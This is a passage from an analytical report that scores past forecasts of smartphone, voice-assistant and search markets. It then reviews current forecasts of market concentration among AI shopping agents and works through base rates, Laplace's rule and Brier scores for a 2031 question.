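Market researchers made more detailed forecasts of operating systems' shares of smartphone sales. In October 2009, Gartner predicted the shares for 2012, expecting Symbian to stay first and Android to climb to second with Google's backing. In March 2011, shortly after Nokia agreed to replace Symbian with Windows Phone, IDC predicted the shares for 2015. The HHIs in the table are calculated from the shares, and the outcomes for 2015 are rounded.

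| System | Gartner's forecast for 2012 (percent) | Outcome in 2012 (percent) | IDC's forecast for 2015 (percent) | Outcome in 2015 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 14.5 | 66.4 | 45.4 | 81 |
| iOS | 13.7 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 16 |
| Symbian | 39.0 | under 7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Windows | 12.8 | 2.5 | 20.9 | 2 |
| BlackBerry | 12.5 | 5.0 | 13.7 | under 1 |
| Approximate HHI | 2,270 | 4,800 | 2,900 | 6,800 |

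Gartner was right that Android would rise, but underestimated its share by 52 percentage points. IDC predicted the right leader and came within a point of Apple's share, but expected Windows Phone to take second place. It forecast a 20.9 percent share for Windows Phone in 2015, the same as its forecast for Symbian in 2011, as if Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia whatever software its phones ran. They did not stay, partly because developers were reluctant to write apps for a third system.

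Both firms forecast a market less than half as concentrated as it became. They started from existing shares and phone makers' plans, and neither allowed enough for a feedback loop between users and developers. IDC still did slightly better than if it had assumed that the market shares it gave for 2011 would continue. Its errors for the five systems added up to about 70 percentage points, compared with about 80 under that assumption.

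An analogy with personal computers might have improved these forecasts, because there too one operating system ran on many manufacturers' machines and attracted most developers. It would have led forecasters to correctly expect a large lead for Android, but it might also have led them to wrongly expect Apple's share to fall to a few percent, as it had in computers.

### Voice assistants and chatbots, 2016 to 2018

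Before ChatGPT, technology companies had tried to put an assistant between people and businesses. Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011. Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014 with the Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests, and Google launched Google Assistant in 2016. That same year, Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented bots as a successor to apps.

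Gartner predicted in October 2016 that 30 percent of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C predicted that voice shopping in the United States and Britain would grow from about $2 billion a year to more than $40 billion by 2022.

Neither change happened on a scale close to that. The news site The Information reported in August 2018 that only about 2 percent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about nine in ten of those who tried it did not buy that way again. People used their speakers mostly for music, timers and simple questions. Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

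Yet the smart-speaker market did concentrate. In 2017 the research firm eMarketer estimated that about 71 percent of American smart-speaker users had an Amazon device and 24 percent had one from Google, which gives an HHI of roughly 5,600. A forecast that one company would dominate smart speakers would have been right for a time, but it would have been almost no help in predicting who controlled shopping. A forecast about AI assistants can fail in the same way if it treats a share of chat users as a share of purchases.

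The comparison with apps contributed to this error. Analysts who asked what would follow the web and the smartphone were using only examples of transitions that had happened. Those examples can help predict who wins after people change their habits, but not how often people fail to change them.

Assistants built on language models have gone much further than Alexa in conversation, with tens of billions of sessions a month. Alexa is still a relevant warning about purchases, because it too reached millions of homes before most people wanted to shop with it.

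### Search volume by 2026

In February 2024, Gartner predicted that traditional search volume would fall 25 percent by 2026 because people would put their questions to generative AI chatbots and other virtual agents instead.

The early evidence was mixed. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in the Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Chatbot use can grow without an equal fall in searches because people also use chatbots to write, code and ask questions they would not have typed into a search engine.

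The forecast is also hard to score because search engines don't publish comparable query counts, and many Google searches now produce an answer written by AI. Such a search could count as traditional because it starts in Google's search box, or as AI use because the person reads the generated answer.

### Forecasts that came true

In August 2007, six months after Keegan's column, the Australian writer Stilgherrian (2007, *My prediction*) predicted on a mailing list that Facebook would beat MySpace in the long term. He argued, less convincingly, that success online required massive, uncontrolled growth and then a sale to someone like Rupert Murdoch before everything collapsed. MySpace had done that, while Facebook stayed independent. An essay from the MySpace period on the technology writer Om Malik's site warned more cautiously that early viral growth did not predict the next big success.

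Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, made a better-reasoned forecast in their 1998 paper on the search engine. From experience with other media, they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. This was not exactly what they had predicted, but it involved the same conflict between a search engine's revenue and its users' interests. They used the analogy to predict how search engines would behave, and did not predict that one firm would hold 90 percent of the market.

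The economist Rufus Pollock argued in *Is Google the Next Microsoft?* that the economics of search pushed the market towards monopoly. The forecast was correct, but the paper appeared around 2009, when Google already had about 80 percent of American searches.

In his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned that people were moving from computers that ran anyone's software to devices that their makers controlled after the sale. Apple opened the App Store a few months later. Zittrain was right about the control but less accurate in predicting that it would reduce innovation, because developers later wrote millions of apps for the iPhone.

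### What kinds of errors people made

The table sorts the unsuccessful and unresolved forecasts by their main error.

| Forecast | Main error | Contribution of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2001: AOL would extend its lead to video messaging | Wrong winner, though the condition prevented a clean test | Made it worse: users' names resembled phone numbers, but users could join several services |
| Keegan, 2007: MySpace was becoming a natural monopoly | Wrong winner; high concentration was right | Similar arguments from the telephone made the leader look too secure |
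| Gartner, 2009: Symbian would lead in 2012 | Wrong winner and too little concentration | Little; mainly a projection from existing shares |
| IDC, 2011: Windows Phone would be second in 2015 | Too little concentration | Little; Nokia's customers were supposed to follow it to Windows |
| Gartner and OC&C, 2016–2018: screenless browsing and voice shopping would become common | A transition that did not come | Made it worse: bots and voice looked like the next apps |
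| Gartner, 2024: search volume would fall 25 percent by 2026 | Unresolved; possibly wrong timing | Unclear; mainly an argument about substitution |

Analogies misled people most when they took one famous success as evidence that a market leader would keep its lead or that a transition would happen. Forecasts of concentration suffered less from analogies. Smartphone forecasters relied on existing market shares, and a suitable analogy might have reduced their error.

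Whether a forecast got the timing wrong or predicted a transition that never came depends on how long one is willing to wait. Chatbots reached a mass audience six or seven years after the enthusiasm of 2016, and with different technology. Judging a forecast fairly requires a rule that the forecaster sets in advance.

An error rate cannot be estimated from these six forecasts, because people remember and repeat striking failures more than correct predictions. Boing Boing quoted Keegan's column in 2018 to argue that Facebook could fall too, and the column resurfaced online in 2026. Hardly anyone quotes Stilgherrian's correct prediction. Correct forecasts can also look obvious afterwards, and then nobody thinks to collect them.

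Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people in the wider debate over whether long-range forecasting is possible also list examples that suit their side, either forecasts that look prescient or embarrassing failures.

### Larger reviews of technology forecasts

Systematic reviews reduce this problem by collecting the forecasts first and then checking the outcomes. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, and could establish the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a ten-year forecast made in 1990, that meant between 1997 and 2003.

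By that rule, 152 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. If Gartner's 2016 forecast about screenless browsing had been in the sample, it would have had to come true by early 2021 to count as a success, because its horizon was four years.

Mullins found that success varied with the method but did not report forecasts by analogy as a separate group. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for qualitative trends, 38 percent for models and 30 percent for scenarios. Expert opinion succeeded only 16 percent of the time, but all 61 of those forecasts came from one document, so the low rate may reflect that document more than expert opinion in general.

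Technology forecasts also succeeded more often than economic ones, in 47 of 128 cases (37 percent) compared with 17 of 91 (19 percent). Market concentration is an economic outcome of a technology, so the economic figure may be the better guide. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of the economic forecasts used scenarios, a method that did poorly across the whole sample.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself, and specific expertise made no difference. This suggests that forecasters are more likely to be right about whether agents will be able to book travel than about which companies will profit from it.

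Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect, and quantitative and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A larger extension of that work checked 1,055 forecasts, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

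In Mullins's later sample, by contrast, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year forecasts. The two results are compatible if accuracy falls mainly within the first decade, which is the period most forecasts about assistants cover.

Some reviews report much better results. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that a 1967 book listed as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half were good and timely forecasts, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communications were correct. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported that experts gave forecasts for 2020 an average accuracy rating of 0.76. This is a graded score, not the share of forecasts that came true. Both reviews mainly cover forecasts of what technology will do, not how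 firms will divide a market.

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's review but found it hard to learn from. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the random guesses that Mullins, and Fye and colleagues, used for comparison. An easy forecast can come true without skill, so a success rate means little unless we know how well a simple method would have done on the same questions.

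Few of the old forecasts or the platform forecasts came with a probability. If IDC had given Windows Phone a 30 percent chance of taking second place, its failure to do so would be little evidence against the forecast, but a 95 percent forecast would have been a serious mistake. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The failed forecast would score 0.09 at 30 percent and about 0.90 at 95 percent. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, a simple standard to beat.

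## Current forecasts for AI agents, and a worked example

Current forecasts about AI agents use much the same facts and differ mainly in which older market they take as a guide. Few give a date and a threshold, and even fewer give a probability.

### Forecasts without numbers

The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville (2026) makes this argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, reasoning that newcomers cannot match the distribution of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have each released personal agents that build on products people already use. Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. The history of app stores supports this reasoning, since Apple and Google used their control of phone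 operating systems to win app distribution.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect AI agents to be "platform agents" by default, serving the companies that control them. They argue that new technologies tend to follow the economy they emerge from, that platform companies already have users and want a return on the billions they have spent on AI, and that challengers want to take the incumbents' position. The last reason makes their forecast different from Colville's, because it would still be right if OpenAI displaced Google and then behaved like Google. They would prefer "agent advocates", which act only for their users and could run on the users' own devices.

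Bostoen and Krämer (2024) give newcomers better odds in *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability*. They compare AI with the shift from desktop to mobile computing, as a rare chance for a small firm to enter through a niche and grow. But an agent on a phone needs an AI model, suitable chips, cloud computing, deep access to the operating system and access to other companies' apps. Firms that already control some of these have a head start, and whoever chooses the preinstalled agent has "significant power to pick winners and losers". Meta and Qualcomm were among the organisations that gave the project support or input.

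In a later report, *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) distinguish two risks. In the near term, the owner of an operating system may shut out rival agents. Later, a successful agent may itself become a gatekeeper and steer its users' purchases.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, doubts that the older markets are a good guide. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that AI has weaker network effects than earlier platforms and that data are becoming more abundant. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have grown as they did if incumbents could simply carry their dominance into AI. ICLE also thinks the Digital Markets Act is poorly suited to AI, because it covers AI features inside a gatekeeper's products but may not cover a separate assistant, however large. In comments to the French competition authority,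 ICLE warned that regulators could act too early as well as too late.

The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that incumbents can lose, but much weaker evidence that the market will stay divided. Google was a newcomer to search, and it ended up with 90 percent of a market that also had weak network effects.

Yann Guthmann, a senior official at the French authority, compared ChatGPT with Google's search engine and Facebook, and suggested that ChatGPT could become "the web for a lot of the population" in five or ten years (Boyce, 2026, *AI chatbot's potential to become web 'gateways' set for French opinion*).

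Suppose that in 2031 OpenAI has 45 percent of the market, Google 30 percent and Anthropic 10 percent. Colville could point out that three firms together have 85 percent, and ICLE could point out that no firm has half. The table gives the precedent behind each forecast and what would be needed to score it.

| Forecast | Main precedent | Scorable? |
|---|---|---|
| Colville: existing gatekeepers may dominate agents | Today's technology giants, especially their control of devices and software | Not without a threshold and a date |
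| Kapoor and colleagues: platform agents are the default | Search, social media and online marketplaces | Barely, since aspiring platforms such as OpenAI also count; the share of agents under users' own control would be a fairer test |
| Bostoen and Krämer: a rare opening, with incumbents ahead | The shift from desktop to mobile | In part, by checking on a set date whether preinstalled agents lead on most phones |
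| ICLE: AI is unlikely to be winner-takes-all across sectors | None; it doubts the comparison | Only with a list of sectors drawn up in advance |
| Guthmann: ChatGPT could become "the web" for many people | Google Search and Facebook | No, because "a lot of the population" has no agreed size |

### Forecasts with numbers and dates

*Google Will Take OpenAI's Chatbot Crown in Early 2027* (2026), from the research firm EMARKETER, forecasts that Google will overtake OpenAI in early 2027. A summary of the underlying report by Elliott, in *US GenAI consumer adoption forecast*, indicates that the forecast is for American users in the first quarter, and that OpenAI's users remain more engaged.

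The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a Google user. EMARKETER leaves out people who use ChatGPT through other companies' products, such as Bing. Its notes describe AI Mode, a conversational tab within Google Search, which suggests that AI Mode's users count towards Google's total. Someone who counted only the Gemini app could reach the opposite verdict. EMARKETER also estimates user numbers itself, so it would in effect be judging its own forecast.

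The best-known forecast for agent-driven shopping is French. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, agents' share of traffic to French shopping sites could rise from less than 5 percent to between 20 and 25 percent by 2030. The full opinion attributes the figure of nearly 25 percent to some consultation respondents. The Autorité did not model the figure, and said it was too early for definitive scenarios.

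Agents' share of traffic would have to grow by about 50 percent a year to go from 5 to 25 percent in four years. For comparison, unpaid search results supplied about 39 percent of traffic to French shopping sites in the first half of 2024, and direct visits supplied about 48 percent. A share of 25 percent would make agents a major channel, but a smaller one than unpaid search was.

This estimate has a date and a number, but someone would have to fix the list of shops and the method of counting visits before it could be checked. The success of agents could also make it wrong, because when people complete their purchases inside an assistant, the shop gets an order but no visit. The estimate covers only the size of the channel, so it could be right whether there is one dominant assistant or twenty small ones.

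Traders have bet on an AI assistant's market share at least once. Struct's *Will ChatGPT's global AI chatbot market share be less than 78%* records a prediction market on Statcounter's figure for October 31, 2025. The rules specified the source and its settings, excluded later revisions and covered the case where no figure appeared, so anyone could check the outcome. Each contract in such a market pays $1 if the event happens, so its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. The last trades implied a 1 to 2 percent chance that ChatGPT's share would be below 78 percent.

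Those prices are weak evidence. Only 27 people traded, for a total of $538, and the rules referred to data from mid-October, so traders were probably forecasting about two weeks ahead. A companion market, Struct's *Will ChatGPT's global AI chatbot market share be 84% or higher*, had a volume of $39,000 but only 13 traders. A question on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026 drew about $2 million. ChatGPT's share did fall below 78 percent within months. It was 76.85 percent in April 2026, down from 84.21 percent a year earlier, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026).

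Forecasting sites also have questions on related topics. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) showed an 82.5 percent probability for 2027, from just two forecasters. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) asked which company would top a public ranking of models on May 22, 2026. Both questions have clear rules, but a company can earn $100 billion or build the best model without controlling how people shop.

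### Writing a question

A forecast of concentration needs a market, a measure, a threshold and a date. The measure needs the most care, because studies of the same market can produce different shares. ChatGPT's share of the mobile app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in early 2026, according to Apptopia data reported in Fortune. The Smith School of Business (2026) describes research that put the share at roughly 79 percent, using data on app use from May 2023 to December 2025. A question about whether ChatGPT had "more than half of the app market" could resolve either way unless it specified the measure.

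The worked question uses the value of completed purchases and bookings instead:

*Will one firm's assistants handle more than 50 percent, by value, of the purchases and bookings that consumers worldwide make through assistant agents in 2031?*

A second version asks whether the three largest firms will together handle more than 60 percent.

Some rules settle likely disputes in advance. A purchase counts if the agent places the order, even if the user has to approve it. All of a firm's assistants count together. An order through Siri counts for Apple, not Google. Agents that belong to a marketplace count too, so Amazon's shopping assistant competes with ChatGPT. The answer comes from the first estimate that a regulator, card network or research firm on an agreed list publishes by June 30, 2032. If none publishes one, the question is void. This is a real possibility because nobody publishes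 such figures today.

### Counting the precedents

Two of the four usual precedents now have a firm with more than 50 percent of the world market. Google has about 90 percent of web search, and its Android system has 68.5 percent of mobile web traffic. In cloud computing, the largest firm, Amazon, has 28 percent.

App stores narrowly miss the threshold. HarmonyOS has 24 percent of phone sales in China and 5 percent worldwide, which implies that China buys about 21 percent of the world's phones. Android phones sold outside China then make up about 61 percent of the world total. If Google Play has 80 percent of downloads on those phones, and all phone owners download equally, it has about 49 percent of all downloads. The count below treats app stores as a miss, but they would be a hit if Google Play's share on those phones were 83 percent.

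All four precedents pass the second threshold. Google alone passes it in search, Android and iOS together hold nearly the whole mobile market, and Google's and Apple's app stores have about 69 percent on the same rough calculation. The three largest cloud companies pass narrowly, with 63 percent.

A simple formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, turns such counts into probabilities:

probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

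Before any cases are counted, the rule treats every underlying success rate as equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a perfect score in a few cases does not produce a forecast of 100 percent. Four successes in four cases give 5/6, or 83 percent. Two in four give 3/6, or 50 percent, the same as with no cases.

Under the same assumption, four cases can establish little about the underlying rate. After two successes in four, there is a 90 percent chance that the rate lies between 19 and 81 percent. After four in four, the range is 55 to 99 percent. Even these ranges assume that the cases are independent and a fair sample, and the usual precedents meet neither condition.

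Counting mobile operating systems and app stores as one case removes the clearest overlap. All three cases then pass the three-firm test, which gives a forecast of 80 percent. The one-firm forecast, previously 50 percent, depends on which product represents the combined case. It rises to 60 percent with Android, because two of the three cases pass, and falls to 40 percent with Google Play, because only search passes.

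A broader reference class is the eight platform markets compared earlier by their features. Search, mobile operating systems, American ride-hailing, social networks and PC office software count as having one firm above 50 percent. Cloud computing and game consoles do not. Messaging has different leaders in different countries and no worldwide shares to count, so this report scores it as a miss on both tests. Five of the eight markets therefore pass the one-firm test, and seven pass the three-firm test. Laplace's rule, which adds one hit and one miss to each count, turns these into estimates of 60 percent for one firm and 80 percent for three.

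The 55 categories of Shopify apps suggest the opposite. An app with more than half of a category adds more than 2,500 points to the category's HHI by itself. Only 11 of the categories (20 percent) had an HHI that high, so at most 11 could have had such an app. That gives a forecast of no more than 21 percent.

| Reference class | One firm above 50 percent | Forecast (percent) | Three firms above 60 percent | Forecast (percent) |
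|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four usual precedents | 2 of 4 | 50 | 4 of 4 | 83 |
| Mobile systems and app stores as one case | 2 of 3 | 60 | 3 of 3 | 80 |
| Eight platform markets | 5 of 8 | 60 | 7 of 8 | 80 |
| 55 Shopify app categories | at most 11 of 55 | at most 21 | not available | – |

These counts use recent or historical shares, but the question is about 2031, roughly five years after the launch of mass-market personal agents. Measuring the precedents at a similar age would change some of the results. Google had only 36.5 percent of American searches in 2005, seven years after its founding. Amazon had few serious rivals in cloud computing in 2011 and may well have held more than half of that market. Android already had 66.4 percent of smartphone sales by 2012, five years after the first iPhone. If app stores are still scored as a miss, the total would remain two of four, but the two would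 be mobile and cloud computing instead of mobile and search.

### Adjusting for what is known about assistants

Base rates leave out what is known about assistants themselves. A forecaster can include it by multiplying the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, as in the earlier count of independent precedents. The factor is the probability of seeing the evidence in a market heading for the outcome, divided by the probability of seeing it in a market that is not. A factor of 0.5 lowers a forecast of 50 percent to 33 percent.

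Multi-homing lowers the chance that one firm will take more than half, because people who already use several assistants can easily move an errand from one to another. But since most of them rely mainly on one, the effect may be small. Multi-homing is less informative about the three-firm test, because people may divide their errands among the same three firms.

Defaults make a majority easier for some firms to reach and harder for others. Suppose that each person uses one agent, that Gemini is the default on 60 percent of the world's phones, and that 34 percent of people never reconsider a default, as in the search experiment. Google then gets about 20 percent of users from defaults alone. To reach half of the market, it needs 45 percent of the people who do choose, while OpenAI, which has no phone of its own, needs 76 percent. Defaults also helped produce Google's share of search, so the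 base rate already reflects part of their effect, and the factor should cover only the ways in which assistants differ from the precedents.

Evidence on access is also mixed. Rival assistants are due to get much deeper access to Android phones in the EU by August 2027. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* explains that gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) must also let users uninstall a preinstalled agent that is not essential, but must offer a choice screen for agents only if their own agent is designated as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. Such a designation looks unlikely soon, because the European Commission recently decided not to extend the DMA to generative AI services, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

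Being built into another company's device may also help an AI agent less than it appears. The Autorité de la concurrence cites press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with its integration into Apple's products, which it thought gave ChatGPT too little exposure. If Amazon and other large retailers accept only their own agents, purchases could spread over many firms, which would make both outcomes less likely.

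The table turns this evidence into factors. The evidence in the second column comes from surveys, experiments and official decisions, but every factor is a judgement.

| Evidence | Basis | Factor for one firm | Factor for three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-homing | Survey of American AI users | 0.5 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Defaults | Experiment on desktop search | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Access | EU decisions; Amazon's policy on outside agents | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.2 |

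For one firm, multiplying the three lowest factors gives 0.24 and multiplying the three highest gives 1.8, so a base rate of 50 percent becomes anything from 19 to 64 percent. For three firms, the combined factors range from 0.4 to 1.8. Multiplication treats the three kinds of evidence as independent, but they are not. For example, a default matters less to people who already use several assistants.

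### A range of answers

With base rates of 50 to 60 percent, the adjusted forecast for one firm runs from 19 to 73 percent. Using the Shopify categories instead could lower it to 6 percent. With base rates of 80 to 83 percent, the forecast for three firms runs from 62 to 90 percent.

These ranges show how far reasonable choices can move the answer. They are not confidence intervals, and their midpoints are not best estimates. Changing the threshold moves the forecast based on the four precedents by 33 points. Replacing the eight platform markets with the Shopify categories moves the one-firm forecast by at least 39 points. With a base rate of 50 or 60 percent, the judgements about assistants move it by 45 or 47 points from lowest to highest.

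The three-firm forecast is steadier partly because its condition is easier to meet. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have more than 84 percent of users, so a forecaster who assumed no change would also say yes. That forecaster could still be wrong about purchases. The Autorité de la concurrence sees a real opening for newcomers in agent shopping because no firm has yet secured a leading position there.

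If one firm does pass 50 percent in 2031, a forecast of 19 percent will have a Brier score of 0.66 and a forecast of 73 percent will have a score of 0.07. If none does, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.53. One outcome is not enough to tell which reference class was better, since either forecaster could have been lucky. Separate questions for groceries, flights and hotels in several countries would give a better test, provided forecasters recorded their probabilities before the results came in.
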